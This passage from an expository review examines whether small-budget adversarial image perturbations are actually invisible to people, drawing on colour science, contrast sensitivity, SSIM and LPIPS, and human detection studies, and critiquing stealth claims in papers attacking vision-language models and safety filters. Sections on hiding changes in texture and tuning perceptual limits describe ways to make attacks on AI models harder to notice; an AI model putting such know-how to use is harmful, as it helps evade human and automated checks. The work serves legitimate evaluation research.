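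These changes were twice the usual budget or more, and the viewing time was very short. Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, removed both limitations. They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and altered the images with the same repeated sign steps and clipping as ordinary attacks. In each trial, an online participant saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose, with no time limit, the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, across the four budgets, for how far the choices exceeded the 50% expected by chance, in percentage points.

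| Experiment | Participants | The two versions | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat photograph pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph pushed away from it | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph with the perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph pushed towards another class, such as "truck" | 5 to 7 |

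Experiment 4 is the most convincing. In Experiment 2, an attack might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In Experiment 3, the aligned perturbation looked more distorted than the mirrored one, although a separate check indicated that participants were not choosing on that basis. Experiment 4 asked two questions about the same pair of pictures, such as which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. The answers changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or noisier picture cannot explain.

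The effect grew with the budget, but it was already measurable at a budget of 2. In Experiment 4, participants at that budget chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, the rate expected if the perturbation determined 4% of choices and the rest were coin tosses. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time, which by the same calculation corresponds to the perturbation determining 71% of its choices.

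Participants don't seem to have known that anything was guiding them. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a Google DeepMind article about these experiments, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A perturbation of 2 levels can therefore affect viewers without their noticing it. A perturbation of 16 levels can affect them while preserving the content of the picture. Even at that budget, participants asked to name the object in a single altered picture made relatively few errors.

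Whether an indistinguishable change can have an effect depends on how one tests for a difference. If viewers only report that they see no difference, the change may still slightly influence their choices. A test that makes them guess many times which picture is which can detect information they use without being aware of it.

The main experiments asked participants which picture looked more like a cat, not whether anyone had altered it, so they do not show how many participants could have found the change. Veerabadran and colleagues also designed their perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, so images from an ordinary attack may influence people less. More generally, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that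 agreement dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the answers on offer. The earlier studies they were questioning had mostly used synthetic or visibly altered images. Experiment 4 is less open to this objection because the pictures stay the same and only the question changes.

### The argument from the budget

The usual argument that an attack within a budget of 16 is hidden has four steps:

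1. No colour value moves by more than 16.
2. People do not see changes that small.
3. So viewers cannot tell that anyone has altered the picture.
4. So the attack is stealthy.

Papers often infer from the budget alone that the changes are invisible. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 16/255 "to ensure that the resulting perturbations remain visually imperceptible". *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that a limit on the norm "ensures the adversarial perturbations remain imperceptible". *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a single l-infinity bound with the phrase "perceptual imperceptibility or norm constraints", as if the two were interchangeable.

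In their introduction, Kwak and colleagues say the constraint makes visible artifacts "less likely", which is a weaker and more defensible claim. Their results also fit this claim better. They use six measures of imperceptibility to compare attacks, and report that theirs scores 13.8% lower on LPIPS than the best competitor. If the constraint ensured that nobody could see the changes, there would be no reason to rank attacks that satisfy it by how visible they are.

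Some researchers still use the language of imperceptibility without accepting that a small budget guarantees it. Dai and colleagues call the budget an "imperceptibility constraint" but write that it "alone does not ensure imperceptibility", and show visible artifacts from two strong attacks at 16/255. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, begins by describing small perturbations that leave an image visually unchanged, and later warns that distance in the norms used to measure them is not a reliable proxy for perceptual similarity.

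The first step of the argument is secure, because the attack ends by clipping, and anyone with both files can check it by subtraction.

The claim that people do not see changes that small is empirical, and it could refer to a change in one value or in all of them. Nobody is likely to spot a single blue value that has risen by 16 in a photograph with 150,528 values. People may still see the change when every value moves by 16 at once, just as sand covering a table is easy to see although a single grain is hard to find. The argument requires the whole perturbation to be imperceptible, but the budget limits only the change to each value.

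One visible counterexample refutes the claim that every change within the budget is imperceptible, and uniform brightening provides one when viewers can compare the image with the original. A claim about most images from a particular attack needs a measurement of how often viewers notice the changes. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, viewers who knew they were looking for perturbations labelled 42% of the altered images as perturbed at a budget of 16/255. Computed scores also vary widely within a budget. In *VeilLens* (2026), two attacks with the same limit of 8/255 had LPIPS scores that differed by a factor of 7.7. Such scores are only a substitute for human judgments, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes that lower scores support a claim of less measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility".

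Researchers disagree about the budget at which changes become visible. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes a budget of 8/255 on the small CIFAR-10 images as "aggressive, slightly perceptible". Kwak and colleagues use twice that budget on larger photographs to ensure imperceptibility.

The move from "people do not see it" to "viewers cannot tell" can also hide a change of meaning. If researchers look through their altered images and notice nothing odd, that is some evidence that the changes go unnoticed, but it does not show that a suspicious viewer would miss them. Alternatively, "imperceptible" may simply mean "within the budget". The second step is then true by definition, but it is no longer about viewers, so the third does not follow.

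Stealth matters only if somebody will look at the picture in time and would stop the attack if they saw the change. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) is unusual in stating this assumption explicitly. It studies harmless images altered so that a safety filter wrongly rejects them. The attacker relies on ordinary users to pass these images on, so the perturbation must be imperceptible "to ensure users do not detect tampering and images continue to circulate naturally". The paper enforces imperceptibility with a small l-infinity budget. But the attack would also work if users saw some grain, thought nothing of it and shared the image anyway.

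An attack can be stealthy even if people could see its changes, for example when only software reads the image. Invisibility to people also does not guarantee stealth, because a program may flag an image in which no viewer sees anything wrong.

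## Why a limit on each pixel does not determine visibility

The budget limits how much each stored colour value can change, but viewers see the light a screen gives off. Whether they notice a change in that light depends on how bright the area was, which colours changed, how fine the pattern is, what surrounds it, and how far they are from the screen.

### A grey patch raised by 16 levels

The light a screen emits is not proportional to the stored pixel value. Under sRGB, the standard that most screens and image files follow, a grey of 128 emits about 22% as much light as white. Perceived brightness is not proportional to light either. CIELAB, a colour scale from the International Commission on Illumination, roughly corrects for this. Its lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and equal steps are meant to look about equally large. The table converts three changes of 16 levels to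 CIELAB lightness.

| Stored grey value | Extra light | Lightness before | Lightness after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 | 179% | 4.7 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| 128 to 144 | 29% | 53.6 | 59.8 | 6.2 |
| 224 to 240 | 17% | 89.2 | 94.8 | 5.6 |

The second column is a form of Weber contrast, which compares a difference in light with the light around it. *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, a study of early vision, computes this contrast by subtracting the local average intensity and then dividing by that average. The dark change is about ten times as strong as the bright one by this measure, but only about a third larger in CIELAB.

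Light in the room also affects how visible the change is. If reflections on the screen add 1% of white's luminance to every patch, the dark patch's rise shrinks from 7.6 to 4.9 while the other two hardly change, so the dark patch goes from the most affected of the three to the least.

Whether a rise of 6.2 is noticeable depends on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people detect under given conditions. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports some of these differences in levels. The median participant noticed a change when every colour value in a photograph of a panda had moved 9.5 levels towards the middle of the scale. Near mid-grey, that is about 3.7 units of lightness, so a change of 16 levels is about 1.7 times the threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the participants looked at photographs, and two plain patches that touch along an edge would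 probably be easier to tell apart.

### Colour

The grey patch stayed grey because red, green and blue rose by the same amount, but the budget also allows them to change separately. CIELAB has two more axes, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours is the straight-line distance across all three axes. Each change below starts from a grey of 128 and has an l-infinity norm of exactly 16.

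| Change | Change in lightness | CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|
| All three colours rise | +6.2 | 6.2 |
| Only red rises | +1.4 | 6.6 |
| Only blue rises | +0.5 | 9.2 |
| Only green rises | +4.5 | 12.0 |
| Green rises, red and blue fall | +3.1 | 22.5 |

The green tint in the last row is more than three times as far from the original in CIELAB as the neutral brightening. CIELAB distances match perceived differences only roughly, but that inaccuracy is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

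The distances apply to patches big enough to see as areas. People see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness and only poorly through differences in colour, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution. Green supplies about 72% of the brightness of an sRGB grey, red 21% and blue 7%. A single speck whose blue value is raised by 16 levels is therefore very hard to find, although a whole patch with the same change looks slightly blue.

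### Fine patterns, distance and magnification

Suppose an attacker turns a flat grey of 128 into vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between 112 and 144. Every value has moved by 16, as in the brightened patch. On a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 cm, one degree of the visual field covers about 42 pixels, or 21 pairs of stripes, which is a spatial frequency of 21 cycles per degree.

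Contrast sensitivity describes how little contrast a person needs to see a pattern of a given fineness. In central vision it is highest at a few cycles per degree and falls to zero at around 50 or 60. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* also found that observers needed more contrast to detect finer patterns.

From two metres away, the stripes reach 70 cycles per degree, and the eye blends them into an even grey. Their average light is only 2% higher than the original's, so the patch looks about 0.5 units lighter, while the uniformly brightened patch looks 6.2 units lighter from any distance. Fine noise can therefore be harder to see than a flat change of the same amplitude.

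If the viewer enlarges the picture four times without smoothing, the stripes become obvious because they have about 5 cycles per degree at 60 cm, close to the spatial frequency at which the eye is most sensitive. The changes in the same file can therefore be imperceptible on a phone but visible on a large monitor.

Random noise fades more slowly with distance than these stripes. It contains coarse variation as well as fine, because neighbouring pixels sometimes change in the same direction by chance. An attack's perturbation may contain even more coarse variation, since the gradient often has the same sign across groups of neighbouring pixels.

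### Masking by texture

A pattern already in the picture can hide another on top of it, an effect called masking. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target when the masking pattern had 40% contrast than when it had 15%. Away from the centre of vision, the contrast they needed also rose as the masking pattern grew larger, then levelled off. The visibility of a change can therefore depend on the texture around it as well as the texture beneath it.

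Photographs mask coarse changes better than very fine ones because their contrast energy falls as spatial frequency rises. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* found this pattern in more than 26,000 photographs of objects, and it holds for natural images generally. Pixel-sized noise stays hidden partly because the eye is poor at fine detail, and a viewer can overcome that by zooming in.

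How a texture is arranged also affects how visible it is. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* tested the idea that people are most sensitive to the regularities that vary most across natural images. Relationships between pairs of points vary much more across these images than relationships among three or four. If the idea is right, a perturbation with a regular relationship between neighbouring pixels should be easier to see than a less orderly one of the same size.

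### Measuring the threshold for different patterns

Sen, Zhu and colleagues published a revised account of the 2019 experiment in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020). They had found in their survey that in most papers the norm was chosen out of habit or without a stated reason, and they wanted to know whether any norm matches what people notice.

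The researchers took photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square, and made ten patterns of change for each. Eight patterns moved colour values towards the middle of the scale, and ranged from changing a single red value to changing the whole picture. The other two were perturbations from FGSM and PGD. Participants started with the original and strengthened the change one step at a time until they could just notice a difference. They could return to the original to compare, or give up if they saw nothing after 128 levels.

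The researchers recruited 68 people online and excluded anyone using a phone. Four extra trials contained a sudden burst of noise at step 20, and the analysis kept only the 42 participants who stopped within two steps of the burst in all four. The table gives the typical thresholds from the two versions of the paper.

| Photograph | What changed | Threshold in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | FGSM perturbation | 4 |
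| Panda | Every value in a central box of 101×101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 9.5 |
| Cat | Every value in a central box of 101×101 pixels | 12 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Cat | Every value in a central box of 8×12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 |

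A budget of 16 is well above the first three thresholds and far below the last five. No single budget could suit them all.

Noise can be easier to see than a smooth change. Participants noticed FGSM's noise on the panda at less than half the level at which they noticed a shift of the whole picture. They were probably close enough to resolve the noise, which adds grain to smooth areas, while the shift adds no texture and grew by only one level at a time.

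Two comparisons are evidence against using any norm of this family to predict visibility. On the cat, participants noticed changes to 288 red values at 37 levels when the values surrounded the eyes, but only at 62 levels when they were scattered. These norms don't depend on where the changes are, so the two patterns have the same norm when every value changes by the same amount. On the panda, changes to 288 values were easier to notice when they covered all three colours of 96 pixels than when they were all red. This fits the fact that people see fine detail mainly through brightness, since red contributes only about a fifth of it.

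In a third comparison, participants noticed a change to the whole panda picture at 9.5 levels, but noticed it at 6 levels when it was confined to the large box. Confining a change to part of a picture cannot increase any norm of the change, yet here it made the change easier to see. The researchers suspect that the box's edge stood out against the black-and-white animal.

### The two errors a norm can make

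Sen and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a budget can disagree with viewers, and illustrate both with a budget of 8:

- The budget can exclude changes that people do not notice. The small box on the cat became noticeable at 35 levels, but the classifier Inception v3 already called the picture a lynx from 20 levels. A defender who considered only changes of up to 8 would miss this attack, and so would a typical viewer.
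- The budget can admit changes that people do notice. The typical participant saw the FGSM perturbation on the panda at 4 levels, half of what the budget allows.

Raising the budget to 16 would not fix the first error, since the box attack starts working at 20, and it would make the second error worse. Lowering the budget to 3 would exclude the visible FGSM noise, but it would also exclude many more changes that nobody sees.

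If a measure matched perception perfectly, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size under it. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest of these sizes by the smallest, a ratio that would be 1 for a perfect measure.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| l3 norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
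| Distance between a classifier's internal representations (l2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

The l3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, had the smallest spread of all the measures tested in the 2019 version of the paper, but that spread was still considerable. SSIM, a similarity score designed with human vision in mind, did far worse than the norm it might replace.

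That comparison is a little unfair to SSIM. Some of the patterns altered a single value, which inflates the ratio because such a change barely affects a score averaged over the whole picture. The calculation also leaves out about half of the trials with those patterns, in which participants gave up without seeing anything. The l-infinity norm still scores poorly, because a budget strict enough to hide the most visible pattern would be 14 times stricter than necessary for the least visible one.

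The study used only three photographs, and its participants always saw the original first. The thresholds therefore apply to side-by-side or before-and-after comparison. A viewer who never sees the original might notice only a larger change.

### Closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) made the related argument that closeness under an Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. Two pictures can look similar even when the norm between them is large, and different even when it is small.

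Two images can look alike without having close pixel values, because a slight rotation or shift can change the stored values greatly. When an edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some values change by 255. Sharif and colleagues give two examples, small photographs of a dog and a horse that look much the same after such a change. In each, at least one value changed by 0.87 or more on the 0–1 scale, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed.

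To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. One study used 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels. They used PGD to make two altered versions of each photograph within that budget. After every step, they adjusted one version to keep its SSIM with the original high and the other to make it low. Each participant saw only one kind of picture and chose among ten labels.

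| Pictures | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals | 91% |
| Altered, with SSIM kept high | 79% |
| Altered, with SSIM made low | 36% |

People thus usually recognised some pictures but not others, even though all were within the same budget. A study of handwritten digits found an even larger gap. An ordinary attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, and participants still read 97% of the digits correctly. When a researcher changed 4.5% of the pixels by hand to mislead people as well as the classifier, participants read 3% correctly.

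The photograph study used a larger budget than 16, on pictures only 32 pixels wide, so its percentages do not apply to ordinary photographs. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller budget might make it impossible to mislead people about what a picture shows. They also stress that they did not show that published attacks make visible changes. They argue that the budget permits visible changes, so if an attack's images look unchanged, something other than the budget must be responsible.

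Sen and colleagues add that people can notice changes much smaller than those that alter their answer about what a picture shows. Sharif's test was therefore lenient, and the budget of 0.1 still failed it.

### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Many papers now report a perceptual score alongside the budget. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. In its usual form, the score for one window is

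SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2s + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂)

Here μ and μ′ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ² and σ′² are the windows' variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when their pixel values rise and fall together. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

The formula accounts for some masking. The table applies it to changes of 16 levels in a window with an average value of 128. The textured window has a standard deviation of 40.

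| Change | Flat window | Textured window |
|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Values rise or fall by 16 at random | 0.19 | 0.93 |

SSIM correctly penalizes noise much more on a flat background than on texture. But it gives a uniformly brightened image an almost perfect score, even though viewers can easily see the change when the original is beside it. The calculation also leaves out viewing distance, so noise on a flat background gets the same low score even when the viewer is too far away to see it.

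LPIPS compares two pictures using a neural network instead of a fixed formula. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, it passes both pictures through an image classifier, scales the internal activations at each position to a length of 1 and compares them. It weights the differences to fit a collection of human judgements.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker et al., 2025) reports both scores for a dataset of 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. The table compares its averages with those from *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, whose attack had a budget of 8/255.

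| Source | Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence* | JPEG, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence* | Attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| *Vision-Language Model Confidence* | Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

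In RAID, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 multiplied LPIPS by about 2.7. The attack also took steps three times as large at 16, so part of the rise may come from the attack using a larger share of its budget. Eddoubi and colleagues write that they "do not describe the RAID perturbations as imperceptible". They call the changes at 16 and 32 "clearly measurable" and warn that even a low LPIPS does not guarantee that a perturbation is invisible.

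The second group of results shows how much the choice of score matters. The attack at 8/255 is about as large a change as the crop by LPIPS but a much milder one by SSIM, because the crop shifts edges and SSIM penalises shifts heavily. Distortion also varied widely between images. The most distorted image had an LPIPS of 0.385, nearly six times the mean.

LPIPS and SSIM scores can diverge even more. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports two versions of an attack with LPIPS scores of about 0.24 and 0.38 but nearly the same SSIM, about 0.96. In RAID, an LPIPS of 0.24 went with an SSIM of only 0.63. The same 2026 paper reports that JPEG compression had lower LPIPS scores than the attack, even though it introduced significant artefacts.

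### Fooling the scores themselves

A high SSIM does not guarantee that two pictures show the same thing. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. A noisy copy of the original, with no change to who was in it, scored lower, at 0.87. The slightly rotated horse, which people would recognise at once, scored 0.36.

LPIPS uses a neural network, so it has similar weaknesses to the models under attack. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of pictures that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance, and other pairs in which a small visible change produced a large distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found large LPIPS distances for perturbations with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), small perturbations often changed which of two pictures a metric rated as closer to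 a third, but did not change people's judgments.

These failures matter most when an attack optimises the LPIPS score directly. The score is more informative when the attacker only tries to fool a classifier and the researcher computes LPIPS afterwards, because nothing in the attack favours changes that LPIPS misses. It still needs checking against human judgements. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) built a database of adversarial images with human ratings for this purpose, and used it to test fifteen computed measures as replacements for norms.

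### Limiting visibility more directly

An attacker can replace the budget with a limit closer to human vision, such as a limit on each pixel's CIELAB distance from the original. With a limit of 6.2, an attacker could brighten a mid-grey by 16 levels but could apply the green tint from the colour table by only about 4. This limit accounts for colour and local brightness, but it still applies to each pixel separately, so it treats fine noise the same as a broad patch, and a change in the sky the same as a change in leaves.

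*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* limits LPIPS instead, on the grounds that nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently. LPIPS takes the surrounding pixels into account, but it depends on all the values at once, so the attacker can no longer enforce the limit by clipping each value separately. An attack that searches for the worst image within an LPIPS limit may also find one for which LPIPS is inaccurate.

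In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) used masking. They measured the variety of grey values around each pixel and ran BIM only where it was high, leaving smooth areas untouched. They tested this on 80 ImageNet photographs, with the classifier's certainty in the wrong label set at 99% and no effective budget. Thirty-five participants viewed pairs of pictures for five seconds each and said whether the two were identical.

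Participants called a pair of images identical less than half the time when one came from ordinary BIM, but more than half the time when the attack was confined to textured areas, a statistically significant difference. They still called the latter pairs identical less often than pairs that really were identical. The paper's results therefore do not fully support its description of its attacks as "imperceptible even to an astute observer."

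An attack that hides its changes has fewer pixels to alter, so it needs more steps and must change each of those pixels more. In one demonstration with random regions, Göpfert and colleagues reduced the average strength across the picture from 43% to 14% and then to 4%, and the number of steps rose from 14 to 17 and then to 86. A less visible attack can therefore have a larger l-infinity norm, and a budget of 16 might rule it out while allowing the more visible one. The method also has few pixels where it can hide changes in a picture that is mostly smooth, such as a scanned page.

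Making the changes less visible may also weaken transfer. *VEAttack* (2025) argues that transfer attacks often need "heavy noise" to work on other models, and describes the changes from M-Attack as conspicuous. It bases that description on looking at example images, and it proposes a competing method that has access to part of the target model.

Some restrictions reduce an attack's success only slightly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* capped the largest single change in attacks that normally limit only the total change. In 18 settings, caps of 32 levels or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. In selected ImageNet tests, the capped images also had lower LPIPS scores. These were attacks on classifiers, and a transfer attack might lose more of its success.

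Other attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and try to make the altered picture look natural, for example by shifting its colours. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) calls the noise from norm-based attacks "very obvious to human perception", but also finds the results of two colour-shifting attacks unrealistic and easy to notice. Fazlija (2025) tested six attacks of this kind with 346 participants. Three alter colours and three use image-generating models, and none produced imperceptible changes.

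The most direct method is to let people pick the least noticeable candidates while the attack is still searching, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* did. Different people made consistent choices, but these could differ from a ranking by the l1 norm. The method requires human attention for every image, which makes it impractical for large-scale attacks.

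## What people could see in controlled studies

In one study, viewers labelled 42% of the pictures altered at a budget of 16/255 as perturbed. In another study at that budget, viewers picked out the altered picture 88% of the time. The viewers had different tasks, and most of the gap disappears once both results are on the same scale, so the studies conflict less over whether the changes are imperceptible than the raw percentages seem to suggest.

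### How to read a detection study

Showing viewers the original beside the altered picture tests whether the two are indistinguishable, while showing one picture at a time tests whether the change is undetectable. Viewers in all the studies below knew that some of the pictures were altered, so none of these studies measured how often an unsuspecting person notices a change.

The score a viewer would get by guessing depends on which answers the study allows. If each trial shows two pictures, one of them altered, and viewers must pick the altered one, guessing scores 50%. If viewers can also answer "I can't tell", the guessing score is uncertain, because some people give that answer whenever they are unsure and others never do.

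When viewers judge single pictures, two rates describe their answers. The hit rate is the share of altered pictures they flag as altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean pictures they flag. A hit rate alone says little, since someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer flags clean and altered pictures equally often and so can't tell them apart. Suppose two people each judge 100 altered and 100 clean pictures:

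| | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 80 | 60 | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |
| Viewer B | 40 | 5 | 67.5% | −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39 |

Viewer B finds half as many altered pictures as viewer A but is much better at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones. Viewer A finds more because they call pictures "altered" more readily.

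*Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022), a study of whether people can see very weak flashes of light, points out that viewers in yes-or-no tasks choose their own threshold, strict or loose, and may change it during the test. Because the share of correct answers depends on that threshold, *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) prefers d′. Asking viewers to choose between two pictures largely avoids the problem, because they no longer need a threshold for saying "yes".

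Researchers often define the detection threshold in such a two-choice task as 75% correct or a d′ of 1, according to *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017). The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct.

### Two tests of M-Attack-V2

The 42% figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested their own attack, M-Attack-V2. Participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averaged over ten groups of participants. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that viewers' impressions of clean and altered pictures follow normal distributions of equal width.

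| | Budget of 8 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures labelled "perturbed" (hits) | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean pictures labelled "clean" | 93.1% | 98% |
| Clean pictures labelled "perturbed" (false alarms) | 6.9% | 2% |
| d′ | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| Expected score when choosing the altered one of two pictures | 73% | 90% |
| Expected hits and false alarms with a neutral threshold | 67% and 33% | 82% and 18% |

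Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, who were looking for perturbations, flagged altered pictures 21 times as often as clean ones at a budget of 16, and four times as often at 8. If they could not see the changes, they would have flagged both kinds at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered pictures passed at 16, but participants almost never flagged a clean picture.

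The hit rate was low largely because participants were cautious. With the same eyesight and a neutral threshold, they would have found about 82% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16, but also flagged 18% of the clean ones. The value of d′ is uncertain because a false-alarm rate of 2% is only half a picture out of 25. If the true rate were 4%, d′ would be 1.55, still well above the usual threshold of 1.

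Half of the pictures in the test were altered. At a budget of 16, about 95% of the pictures that participants labelled "perturbed" had been altered, but this share depends on how common altered pictures are. If only one picture in 1,000 were altered and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 98% of the pictures labelled "perturbed" would be unaltered.

In their other test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Each of ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The right-hand column gives each attack's average change per colour value in the paper's main experiment.

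| Attack | Pictures selected as perturbed | Average change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 |

Each participant had to select half of the pictures, so the four rates average 50% whatever the pictures look like. If all 40 pictures had obvious noise, but it was slightly fainter in the 20 made by the two versions of M-Attack, a careful participant would select the other 20. Both versions of M-Attack would then score 0% despite their obvious noise. If nobody could see any of the changes, participants would choose at random and every attack would score about 50%. A score of 30% therefore shows only that participants found an attack's pictures less suspicious than AnyAttack's, not that its changes are invisible.

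AnyAttack was far easier to spot than SSA-CWA, although it changed colour values slightly less on average, so the pattern of the changes must matter. The two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is too small to rank them, because with only ten participants whose scores varied this much, a true difference of up to about ten points in M-Attack's favour would also fit the data.

Ratings can have a similar weakness. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), each participant rated 25 original pictures and 25 altered by each of three attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. The scale combined how noticeable the changes were with how much they harmed the picture's quality, so a low rating could mean that a participant saw no change, or that they saw one and didn't mind it.

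In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no pixel budget, participants rate only how likely it is that someone modified each picture. They rate both real and altered pictures so that researchers can compare the two. Researchers exclude anyone who fails at least two of six attention checks.

### Altered faces beside their originals

The 88% figure comes from Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*. They alter portraits with repeated sign steps to prevent people from training an image generator on them to imitate the person shown. For each budget, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of portraits side by side and chose which picture was perturbed, answering "first", "second" or "both images are the same".

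Volunteers were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16. Xu and colleagues conclude that the changes at 4 are visually indistinguishable, because random guessing among three answers would be right about as often.

That chance level is doubtful. Every pair contained an altered picture, so "both images are the same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference and honestly said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between the two pictures would score 50%. Only someone who picked evenly among all three answers would score 33%. The share of pairs in which volunteers really saw the change therefore depends on what they did when they saw nothing:

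| Budget | Correct answers | Changes seen, if unsure volunteers guessed | Changes seen, if unsure volunteers said "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | Possibly none | 35% |
| 8 | 60.8% | 22% | 61% |
| 16 | 88.3% | 77% | 88% |

Under either assumption, volunteers saw the change in at least about three quarters of the pairs at a budget of 16. At a budget of 4, they could have seen it in none of the pairs or in a third of them, as the data fit both possibilities. A breakdown of the errors would help decide between these possibilities, because volunteers who were guessing would choose the wrong picture about as often as the right one.

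Another study shows that people who see no change may favor one answer instead of guessing evenly. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of one clean and one altered picture. They could also answer that both were clean or that both were altered, so random guessing among the four answers would score 25%. With the paper's own attack, which hides its changes in a small area, participants were right only 4.2% of the time. They can't have been guessing at random, and most of them probably answered that both pictures were clean. If Xu and colleagues' volunteers behaved the same way, much of the 35% at a budget of 4 was real detection.

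Xu and colleagues also report scores from a standard model of comparisons: −0.39 at a budget of 4, 0.28 at 8 and 1.23 at 16. They treat the negative score as confirmation that nobody could see the changes. But the scores are nearly the same as the accuracies (35%, 60.8% and 88.3%) converted to z-scores, so they mostly repeat the same information. Zero on this scale means 50% correct, which is the chance level for a task with two possible answers, but this task had three.

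### Twenty attacks and three kinds of comparison

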